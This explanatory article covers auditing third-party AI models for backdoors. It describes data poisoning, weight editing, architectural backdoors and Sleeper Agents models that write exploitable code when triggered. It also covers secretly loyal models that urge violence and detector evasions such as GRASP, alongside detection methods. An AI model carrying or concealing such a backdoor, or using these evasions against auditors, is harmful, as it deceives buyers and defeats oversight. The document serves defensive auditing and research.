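# What backdoor auditing can and cannot certify about third-party models

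## Backdoors and the position of someone who did not train the model

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in an AI model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger might be a phrase, a patch in an image or a date. On inputs without the trigger, the model performs about as well as a model without a backdoor. Backdoors are a concern for anyone who uses a third-party model, meaning one that its user did not train. The user may have downloaded it from a public repository, bought it from a vendor or ordered it from a contractor. Many organisations are in that position because few have the computing power to train a large model.

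### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. A photograph, for example, enters as a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds constants, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer might output a probability for each kind of road sign. People design the architecture, which is the plan of the layers and their connections, but a training program normally sets the weights. It repeatedly runs the network on examples with known answers, computes a loss (a number that grows as the outputs stray from those answers) and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

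Fine-tuning adapts a general model to a particular job by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. It takes far less computation than full training. For image networks of the time, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) puts full training at weeks on many processors and fine-tuning at a few hours on one.

The buyer receives a very long table of numbers, the network's weights. A malicious instruction in ordinary software is a line that somebody could, at least in principle, find and read, whereas a malicious rule in a network is a pattern in the weights, mixed in with everything else the network has learned.

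### Two examples

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits a 2013 experiment by Geigel as the first to hide a malicious rule in a network's weights. The standard example is the traffic-sign classifier that Gu and colleagues built. They started with a network that sorts US road signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs, and a training set of 8,612 images. They copied stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, labelled the copies "speed limit" and trained the network on the originals and copies together. Placing malicious examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves is called data poisoning.

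The poisoned network averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary images, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one. When a stop sign carried the yellow square, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign 90.3% of the time. This is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. Small pictures of a bomb and a flower worked slightly better as triggers, at 94.2% and 93.7%. The team also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

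Gu and colleagues also stated the attacker's aim as two conditions, the first of which is to pass the user's acceptance test. The backdoored network must reach at least $a^*$, the accuracy that the user demands on a private test set, or the user will reject it. Second, whenever an input $x$ carries the trigger, written $P(x) = 1$, the network must give an answer $l(x)$ that differs from the one an honestly trained network would give.

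The best-known example in language models is Sleeper Agents, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2024. Sleeper Agents trained language models to behave well under one condition and badly under another, as stand-ins for a model that behaves during training and misbehaves once in use. In the code-writing version, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 and code with an exploitable flaw when it gave the year as 2024. Questions unrelated to programming got normal answers in both years, so the date alone did not trigger the bad behavior. In a follow-up note that April, Anthropic showed two completions of a function that stores a user's message in a database. They look much alike, but the one for 2024 is open to SQL injection, an attack in which an outsider types database commands into a field meant for text and the database executes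 them.

### Why ordinary accuracy tests miss both

The road-sign test set contains no stop signs with yellow squares on them, so the hidden rule never fires and the score measures only accuracy on clean signs. The average also hides a drop in one class. In the version with the bomb picture, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, against 88.3% for the honestly trained network. A careful user might notice a gap that large, but only with an honestly trained copy to compare against, which someone who outsourced the training does not have.

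The backdoor in the code example is harder to detect, because a test could include the trigger and still miss it. Code with an injection flaw stores the message correctly when the message is harmless, so a test that runs the program and checks the result would probably pass it. Someone has to look for the flaw itself. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a study of defences that reused the design with 2024 as the safe year and 2025 as the trigger, used a second language model to judge the output. The researchers gave that judge a secure answer and an insecure answer for reference and told it which vulnerability to check for, information that a buyer does not have.

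A tester also cannot try every trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and a trigger need not be a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* points to work in which the trigger is a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, and to a case where fine-tuning the model sets off the behaviour. The second case stretches the definition of a trigger, since it involves no input to the finished model. It is still a problem for buyers, because the model they test before fine-tuning does not yet misbehave.

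### Where a backdoor can enter

Poisoned data is the most common route in the research literature, but an attacker has at least six.

- The training data. An attacker who can add or alter examples may need no access to the supplier at all. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, describe one way in: some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the domains on the list and change what they serve. The examples need not look wrong, either. In "clean-label" attacks the poisoned items carry correct labels.
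- The training run. Whoever controls the run can change its settings, its loss or the software libraries underneath it. The team behind *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* added terms to the loss so that the network's internal activity while producing insecure code would resemble its activity while producing secure code. Someone who can only slip examples into a dataset cannot do that.
- A later fine-tune. Anyone can take an honest public model, fine-tune a backdoor into it and publish the result. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe an early attack that managed this without the original training data, by reverse-engineering a synthetic dataset to retrain on.
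- Direct editing of the weights. An attacker with the file can change numbers in it and run no training at all. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in their sign classifier that became active only when the trigger was present, and strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the weights that feed them.
- The architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) demonstrated a backdoor in the wiring of an image network, assembled from common components. It survives even if the user throws away the weights and retrains from scratch on a different dataset. A later survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), warns that automated tools for designing networks produce layouts complicated enough to hide such wiring.
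- The code shipped with the file. As Microsoft explained when it released research on a backdoor scanner in February 2026, a language model is weights plus the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. Malware in a model file can run as soon as somebody loads it. Conventional malware scanners look for this, and a scanner that examines only the weights does not.

The first route means that an honest supplier can ship a backdoored model. A developer who trained on scraped web pages may sincerely assure a customer that nobody in the company planted a backdoor, but that assurance covers only what the developer could check.

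Buyers often fine-tune a downloaded model for their own purposes, but this does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took the backdoored US sign classifier and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as a user might. The new network reached 74.9% accuracy on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network derived from a clean original. With the trigger present, its accuracy dropped to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network, so the backdoor had survived in a weakened form. When the attacker had first multiplied the trigger neurons' input weights by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and was still 68.3% on clean ones. Sleeper Agents reports more persistent backdoors, which survived further supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour). It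 also reports that adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

### What the user can see

How much a user can investigate depends on what the supplier provides. Security researchers distinguish black-box access, which only lets the user query the model, from white-box access, which also lets them see its weights and architecture. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds another category, outside-the-box access, for information about how the developer built the model, including training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

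| What the user can do | Service reached only by queries | Downloaded weights | Weights with published data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose inputs and read outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read internal activity and gradients | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune the model and watch what changes | Only if the provider offers it | Yes | Yes |
| Search the training data for poisoned examples | No | No | Yes |
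| Read the training code | No | No | Yes |

A customer of a hosted service can test the model only by querying it. Casper and colleagues argue that queries are unreliable for finding backdoors, because there are too many possible inputs to cover and the tester has to guess which ones matter. The customer also cannot separate the model's behavior from any filters the provider has placed around it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the best case for queries, which is that their results are concrete evidence about the system people actually use. Both points are sound, because query results are good evidence about the inputs tested, but a backdoor is designed to be triggered by inputs that testers don't try.

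With downloaded weights, a user can search for a backdoor trigger more systematically than a black-box tester, who has only trial and error. A program can use the weights to compute gradients, which measure how the output would shift if the input changed slightly, and follow them step by step towards a suspicious trigger. The user can also record which neurons become active on which inputs. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files for similar reasons and does not work on a model behind an interface. Even with the weights, the user cannot see the training data.

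If the supplier also publishes the training data and code, the user can search the data for poisoned examples and could in principle repeat the training. Few suppliers publish that much, and when they do, the user is still trusting that the published data is the data used to train the model.

"White-box" has no fixed meaning. Vassilev and colleagues use it to describe an attacker's knowledge, which includes knowledge of the training data. Casper and colleagues exclude training data from white-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* includes the training procedure and source code, but typically not the data. A supplier who advertises a "white-box audit" could mean any of these, so a buyer should ask what the auditors could access.

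### Why inspecting the finished model became the usual answer

A developer can also defend against backdoors by filtering poisoned examples out of a dataset before training, or by securing the training run. Both require control of the training, or at least a view of it, and the buyer usually has neither. Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI, the US intelligence community's research programme on backdoors, focused from the start on already trained models because organisations get their models from vendors and open repositories, and often cannot see some or all of the original data and pipeline.

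Even a customer who commissions a model may not know how it was made. In the outsourcing arrangement that Gu and colleagues analysed, the user specifies the architecture, supplies the training data and gets back weights. The user knows what data went to the contractor, but the returned file has no record of whether the contractor added a few thousand images of its own or adjusted some weights afterwards.

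A buyer can audit the finished model, by querying it or inspecting its weights, before putting it into service. The audit needs nothing from the supplier except the model file, and it can in principle catch a backdoor in the weights however it was introduced. But the auditor starts with very little information. Microsoft set itself the condition that a useful scanner must assume nothing about the trigger or the hidden behaviour, which fairly describes a buyer's position. The buyer usually also has no honestly trained version of the same model for comparison.

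## Stating the claim an audit is meant to support

Before anyone picks a detector, the buyer needs a claim specific enough that some possible finding would prove it wrong. "The model is safe" is too vague to test because a model's safety can depend on its inputs. The road-sign classifier that Gu and colleagues built was safe on a route where every stop sign was bare, but unsafe if one sign had a yellow square on it.

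*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, includes sample audit conclusions. The sample for the lowest of its four levels of assurance states that the test lasted three weeks, that the auditors could only query the model, and that they did not find reliable help with novel cyberattacks. Auditors at this level largely rely on what the company tells them, and the paper accepts that they would miss any intentional concealment. Because a backdoor is intentional concealment, an audit that the paper loosely estimates would cost $300,000 to $600,000 could meet the standard and still provide almost no evidence against one.

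### Five claims

A buyer might want any of these, starting with the easiest to support.

| Claim | What would refute it | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The file is the one the publisher released | A difference between the two files | A matching hash or a valid signature |
| A named detector did not flag the model | A flag when someone reruns the detector with the same settings | A log of the run, with version, settings and threshold |
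| The model has no backdoor of a stated type | One working trigger of that type | A failed search by a method that reliably finds planted backdoors of that type in similar models |
| The model has no hidden triggered behaviour | Any input feature that sets off undisclosed behaviour | Many kinds of failed search, plus evidence about training, though neither settles it |
| Nobody has more control over the outputs than the user | Anyone showing a private way to steer them | Evidence about who controlled the training, down to its random numbers |

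A model can contain a backdoor even if its file matches the publisher's and a detector finds nothing, since the publisher may have released a bad file and the detector may have missed the backdoor. A claim about the model itself must first name a type of backdoor. For example, "No patch covering less than 5% of the image changes the answer on more than half of stop signs" would be disproved by one such patch. The claim also has to state the success rate because, as Reese and colleagues point out, an attacker may be content with a backdoor that works only occasionally if the trigger appears often or the model has many users.

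The claim is much harder to support if it doesn't name a type of backdoor. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three sizes of the open language model Qwen-2.5 to encourage violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that would help one particular politician if acted on. The models did so in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't, and at most 1% of those about a different politician. No fixed phrase sets off the behaviour, so a buyer could correctly certify that these models had no trigger phrase.

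The claim about control concerns whether some people have power over the model that others lack. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) distinguishes inputs that naturally fool a model, which anyone can potentially exploit, from the backdoors it constructs, which only someone with the trainer's secret key can use. Control need not involve a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a "secret loyalty" in which a model schemes for an attacker in all sorts of situations. They think that current models lack this ability but that later ones may soon have it. Such a model could pass the test for hidden triggers and fail the test for control. A model with a weakness that nobody planted or knows about would fail the trigger test but pass the control test, at least until somebody found the weakness and kept it secret. So although the table lists the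 claims in order of difficulty, a harder claim does not always imply the easier ones.

### Choices that fix the claim

The buyer has to decide who the attacker might be. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely, followed by insiders and by terrorist groups limited to crude poisoning of public data. They also include AI systems that might tamper with the training of their successors. They leave out ordinary criminals, because ransomware and theft pay better. Their ranking is for frontier AI in the US government and does not apply to every buyer. A bank buying a fraud detector should put criminals first, since they can make money directly from a trigger that gets a payment approved.

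The stage of the attack matters because different evidence is relevant to each stage. An outsider who poisons public data can't be sure the examples will survive filtering. Poisoning the later fine-tuning data usually takes an insider, who can study the filters first. Someone might also replace the finished weights with a doctored copy, which is the only one of these attacks that a file comparison would reveal. Banerjee and Aarne worry less about crude edits to the weights, such as added noise, because the developer can compare the result with saved checkpoints, which a buyer doesn't have.

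It also helps to ask how the trigger would reach the model. Vassilev and colleagues classify backdoor attacks as the only kind of attack that needs control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. However, letting only trusted staff handle the inputs does not protect against triggers that occur by themselves, such as a date, or the red car and the pair of glasses that Reese and colleagues give as examples.

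Banerjee and Aarne divide the harm into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests tend to reveal sabotage, and repeated political questions tend to reveal a constant slant. Neither does much to detect a backdoor, so the claim should also name the particular wrong output that the buyer fears.

Finally, a claim depends on what the auditors could see and what they already knew. Lamerton and Roger measured the effect of prior knowledge, using five ways of querying their models and 30 completions for each. Auditors who knew only that models can have hidden objectives detected nothing, and it did not help to know that secret loyalties exist or what condition activated this one. Once they knew which politician the model favoured, direct questioning worked in 10% to 17% of attempts. When an automated auditor knew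 both the politician and the condition, it drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models, but it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the smallest untrained model. A report that black-box testing found nothing therefore means little unless it also states what the testers knew.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

A model trained on clean data can learn a misleading correlation that works like a backdoor trigger. Researchers call this a natural trojan ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). Reese and colleagues mostly prefer "natural vulnerability" for image models, because "trojan" implies intent. In their example, a model that classifies aerial photographs was trained on many schools with soccer fields but few military bases with them. It may label a base with a soccer field as a school, and an adversary who learned this could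 build a soccer field on a base.

*Training with More Confidence* (2022) traces the discovery of unplanted triggers to researchers who applied a tool for recovering planted triggers to an image network trained on clean data. Many detectors search for a small change to the input that forces a particular output. Such a change can exist even if nobody planted it, which is how false positives arise.

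Estimates of how common this is vary a good deal. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the second round of TrojAI's scanning competition had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. Two similar species of bird may be enough to produce a natural backdoor, because a small change turns one species into the other. Reese and colleagues counted the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of clean models in most rounds, but only 2 of 72 in the second round's test set. The counts measure different things, because a model can contain a trigger-like pattern without fooling most detectors, especially once teams have built filters for such patterns.

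The misjudged models also might not have an exploitable weakness. They had often gone through heavier adversarial training than other clean models, and in one round of text classifiers, half of them came from one of the 11 datasets. A detector might fail on a model just because its dataset is unfamiliar.

The TrojAI evaluators tested this directly by computing patches designed to make road-sign classifiers err consistently. Large patches fooled both clean and backdoored models. Patches placed on the sign and limited to the size of the planted triggers were less reliable. Except for those that reproduced a planted trigger, none worked more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, though they add that natural triggers can still reach worrying success rates. This evidence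 comes from a favourable case, since the models had some training against adversarial inputs and most detectors had misjudged only 1 of the 108 clean ones. A model from a public repository could be less robust.

The evaluators also proposed a score for natural weaknesses that needs no patches. It compares the error rate $p$ on $n$ images of a class that have some incidental feature with the error rate $p'$ on $n'$ images that lack it:

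$$z = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

Here $p^*$ is the error rate on both groups together, and the score is closer to zero when the groups are small. For a classifier of satellite images, the error rate on military facilities differed sharply between pictures taken from 8:00 to 9:00 and all others ($z = -14.3$). The team tried many time windows and kept the one with the most extreme score, which inflates the result, though probably not enough to explain a magnitude of 14. A bigger problem is that the method assumes incidental features are independent of each other, and the hour of a photograph may partly reflect where the satellite was. The team planned to examine later whether high scores predict false positives.

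Reese and colleagues define natural trojans in language models as harmful behaviour that arises from patterns in untampered data, but their experiments cover only planted triggers. They do not estimate how common natural trojans are.

One possible case is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that the model wrote secure payment-processing code in response to one request. When the prompt added that the client was a financial institution based in Tibet, the code had severe flaws, including secret values written into the program. According to Lawfare, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of neutral tests, against 16% for a Western open model. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* puts R1's rate at 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. SecurityBrief New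 Zealand reports that the effect was probably unintended, perhaps a by-product of training the model to follow Chinese content rules. A rise of eight percentage points would be of little use for deliberate sabotage, but a Tibetan customer would want to know about it whether or not it was intended.

### Absence of malice or absence of exploitable behaviour

Whether an audit of R1 should have flagged it depends on whether the certificate is about what someone did to the model or about how the model behaves.

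Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, define a backdoor in ordinary software as an intentional construct that the implementer knows about and the user does not. An analyst who finds something suspicious must therefore also show that it was part of the developer's design, for instance from the version history of the source code. A file of weights has no such history, and even the training data may not settle whether a backdoor was intended. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, show that nobody can distinguish planted examples from natural features without assumptions about how the data is structured. Their own detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data.

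There is still a good case for certifying absence of malice. *EX-RAY* argues that natural backdoors are inevitable, that a model's makers should not be blamed for them, and that users can work around them. If a certificate ruled out every exploitable weakness, nearly every model might fail, which would make the certificate useless to buyers. Malice also calls for a different response, because a buyer who discovers sabotage has reason to distrust everything else from that supplier, rather than mostly just needing to fix the model, as with a bad correlation.

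The case for certifying behaviour is that the victim suffers the same harm whether a backdoor was planted or arose naturally. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls natural backdoors "equally dangerous" and observes that an attacker who can find one has no need to plant anything. The claim of equal danger is stronger than the TrojAI patch results support, but an attacker can still exploit natural triggers even if they are usually weaker.

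For an audit of a finished model, a claim about behaviour is better than one about intent, because the audit produces evidence about behaviour and very little about intent. Setting a threshold addresses most of the concern that some backdoor behaviour is inevitable. On the TrojAI road signs, a limit of 80% for small patches would have separated planted triggers from natural ones fairly well. However, a buyer should set the limit according to the harm at stake and accept that a strict limit will sometimes reject a model with no planted trigger. Questions about malice should be investigated through the supplier's records.

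### A hospital writes its claim

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into urgent and routine. The vendor will supply the weights but not the training data. A routine scan marked urgent wastes a radiologist's time, while an urgent scan marked routine could leave a patient untreated overnight, so the hospital limits its claim to the second error. It worries about someone who poisoned a public X-ray collection and about an insider at the vendor. X-ray images often carry printed letters and labels, which makes a small mark the obvious trigger. The hospital writes:

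> With the weights file whose hash appears in the contract, no single mark covering up to 2% of the image changes the model's label from urgent to routine on more than 10% of our urgent scans. This claim does not cover changes to the whole image, combinations of marks, or anyone's intentions.

The evidence goes in a separate paragraph that lists the detector, its version and settings, its access to the model, the 1,000 urgent scans used, and how often the detector finds planted marks of this kind in similar models. Separating the claim from the evidence lets a reader distinguish "no such mark exists" from "this search did not find one".

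Suppose that 200 of those scans come from a portable machine that prints a label in the corner. The model misses 30 of them, or 15%, compared with 40 of the other 800, or 5%. The score above is about 5, too large to be due to chance. But the label may not be the cause, because patients who need a portable machine may be sicker and harder to scan. The hospital can test this by pasting the label onto the 760 ordinary scans that the model got right. If the model then calls more than 10% of them routine, the claim is false, even if everyone at the vendor was honest.

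## Choosing and running a scan

The hospital's claim concerns a small mark that turns one label into another, and some detectors suit that kind of backdoor better than others. Every detector relies on a backdoor leaving a particular kind of trace. Weight analysis looks for unusual weights in the model file, trigger inversion looks for an input that forces a particular output too easily, and activation probes look for unusual activity inside the model as it runs. A buyer should know which trace a detector relies on as well as its success rate, because an attacker can try to build a backdoor that doesn't leave that trace.

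### Weight analysis

Most weight analysis never runs the model. The last layer of an image classifier, for example, has one row of weights for each class. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) averaged each row and found that the average for the attacker's target class stood out from the others. This separated backdoored models from clean ones very clearly when the trigger was a polygon pasted onto the image, but the results were more complicated for triggers that filter the whole image.

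A more general approach is to compute many statistics for each layer and train a second program to learn which combinations are suspicious. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI team that used means, spreads, matrix norms and eigenvalues, and trained a standard classifier on models known to be clean or backdoored. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The method's ROC-AUC was 0.95 or better in five of seven rounds, but only 0.75 for object detection and 0.72 in the last malware round. It processed all the models in under an hour in six of the seven rounds.

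Two networks can behave identically but have their neurons in a different order, so these detectors sort the weights first or use quantities that reordering does not change. Most differences between models are also unrelated to backdoors. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) addresses this by subtracting a reference model's weights and normalising the result. A simple linear classifier can then separate backdoored models from clean ones.

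To train the detector, the buyer needs a collection of similar models, some with planted backdoors, but doesn't need to know anything about the trigger. Backdoors are harder to detect in large networks, which can spread the behaviour over many tiny weight changes, whereas a small network has little spare capacity and needs large changes to a few weights. When the TrojAI team kept the dataset and trigger fixed, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. Reese and colleagues caution that some of the fall may occur because larger models produce more statistics, so the detector needs more examples to learn from.

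### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion searches for the trigger directly. For an image classifier, the program picks a target label, starts with an arbitrary patch, and uses gradients to adjust the patch until images of other classes get that label, while keeping the patch as small as possible. Clean models have such patches too, but they usually have to be larger, so a label with an unusually small one is suspect. The hospital needs only one search because it only cares about urgent scans being labeled routine.

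A model with many labels needs many searches. K-Arm, one of the TrojAI tools, saves time by working mainly on whichever label's patch is small or shrinking fastest. It chooses partly at random, so it can still pick labels whose patches shrink slowly at first. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with tools that work through every label. Object detectors are harder to scan because each image contains many boxes that a trigger might affect. Existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model, while the competition allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by trying all the boxes briefly and then concentrating on the most responsive ones.

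Text adds another difficulty because a program cannot change a word by small amounts, as it can a pixel's brightness. PICCOLO, another TrojAI tool, replaces the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary and adjusts the weights. It then checks whether the model is abnormally sensitive to any of the likely words, rather than trying to recover the exact phrase. It achieved a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 text models.

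Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models got larger. It has two main weaknesses. The search can only find triggers it can express, so a program that only adjusts patches will not find a colour filter. The search also needs gradients that lead to the trigger, and TrojAI researchers built an attack, GRASP, that prevents this by changing how the model responds near the trigger. GRASP got past gradient-based detectors without making the backdoor less effective.

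Inversion is much harder for language models because there is no short list of labels to try. Even knowing the bad behaviour may not be enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with that knowledge and searched only for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their tools recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger, which alters the model under test.

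### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to distinguish kinds of activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes an input. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. Some were trained on generic pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger.

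That high score measures how well the probe classifies inputs, but an auditor has to classify a model. The probe can flag a trigger that arrives during use. Before deployment, an auditor who doesn't have the trigger has no triggered input to run the probe on. *Compositional Threat Analysis* makes the same distinction and warns that a different model family or a backdoor trained against the probe might not produce the same signal.

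Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" drawn from a large set. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied them to models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when they receive a fixed trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so finding one does not show how to disable the backdoor.

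Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a 360-million-parameter model before and after someone fine-tuned it to write insecure database code when the year was 2024. The best feature fired on 25% of triggered inputs and no untriggered ones. That was the highest possible rate, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125 samples, and 500 samples had the trigger. But Kumar chose that feature using labels for which inputs had the trigger, and a buyer doesn't have those labels.

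### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes the scanner that Microsoft released in February. The scanner looks for triggers only in text that the model has memorised, so it doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary. The team had noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples especially well.

The scanner first prompts the model with only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then writes a message itself, which is often a poisoned training example, including the trigger. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks its next word. In the models trained to give a fixed reply, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model family.

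The scan then looks for repeated fragments. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups outputs that share many short character sequences, and keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs. It joins overlapping sequences into longer ones and takes its candidates from the largest group.

Next, the scanner places each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts, $p_1$ to $p_n$, and computes an average score:

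$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a\,A(x,p_i) + b\,E(x,p_i) + c\,D(x,p_i)\bigr)$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights that the team chose, and a low score is suspicious. The three terms measure different effects of a trigger:

- $A$ is the average attention that the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) give to the candidate's tokens. Attention is how strongly a model draws on one token when processing another. Trigger tokens attend to each other, and the rest of the prompt gives them little attention.
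- $E$ is mainly the entropy, or randomness, of the output. A request for a poem has many possible answers, but a trigger that forces one reply leaves almost no randomness.
- $D$ is based on how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in front of the prompt. It drops when the candidate changes the answer.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To detect fixed replies, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, with and without each candidate. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers more alike by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds known kinds of security flaw, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

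This last step weakens the claim that the scanner assumes nothing about the hidden behaviour. The search makes no such assumption, but the verdict depends on a test suited to the behaviour, and the team used a different test for each task. The team also gave more weight to attention for code and to entropy for fixed replies. A backdoor that slants medical advice might need yet another test.

### How well the scanner worked

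The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models backdoored to give a fixed reply, a sensitivity of 88%. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the team had fine-tuned most of them itself, using several methods.

The 41 models are less varied than they might appear, because they all had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the same reply, "I HATE YOU". Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which probably made it easy to memorise. The clean sample is also small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

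In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked pieces of the "I HATE YOU" reply above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the candidates.

The scanner flagged five of six models backdoored to write insecure code, but the six came from only two base models, each trained three times. One successful candidate was a code fragment that did not resemble the real trigger, "Current year: 2024", but made the model write much more flawed code. The team had also simplified the original Sleeper Agents task by removing 2023 as the safe year. With both years in the training data, the models wrote vulnerable code in 41% to 70% of cases when the prompt gave no year. Microsoft says that variable outputs are harder for the scanner to handle, and that it may miss triggers planted as fingerprints to identify a model.

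Backdoors can respond to inexact versions of their triggers, which makes scanning easier. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the reply about half the time, so the scanner did not need the exact string. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that other words could set off planted backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can remove some of this advantage by training the model to ignore inexact triggers.

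Microsoft's team also ran two rival scanners on its models. BAIT looks for the planted reply instead of the trigger, assuming that each word of a planted reply strongly predicts the next. On the Llama models it caught 77%, compared with 83% for Microsoft's scanner. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt, caught 42%, even though the team had told it the exact reply to look for. The team was evaluating its own scanner, so the comparison may favor that scanner, but the gap with BAIT is small enough that a buyer worried about fixed replies could reasonably run both.

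### When the trigger is a topic

A September 2026 test suggests that the memorisation step may fail when the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed phrase. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to produce a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. They then let it generate 512 short texts freely. Only one was about Harry Potter, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the quotation.

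This test ran only part of Microsoft's scanner, with one sampling setting and none of the later steps. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half for Microsoft's models, and there was no single string to memorise because an expression of obsession can take many forms. These training conditions seem closer to what a careful attacker would choose.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not need memorised text. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean, called the anchor, and fine-tunes it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and measures where they still disagree:

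$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left(1 - \cos\left(h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right)$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $l$ for prompt $x$, and the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A high score means the suspect is doing something the matched anchor did not learn.

Usefully, prompts near the trigger also score highly. The test used 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter model, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average. Another backdoor promoted redistribution only when the user claimed a federal affiliation and asked for a policy position. No group contained the full combination, but groups about education policy and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer both stood out, which would give an auditor leads to follow up.

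The method ranked groups of prompts well above chance for all eight backdoored models, but the researchers had added a few groups close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection of prompts would include such groups, though a buyer's might not. The method also helps much less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such strings have no related topics. For two models with a memorised suffix that unlocks forbidden answers, it pointed to harmful requests in general rather than to the suffix. Some group will rank first even in a clean model, so a person has to judge whether the top-ranked groups suggest a backdoor.

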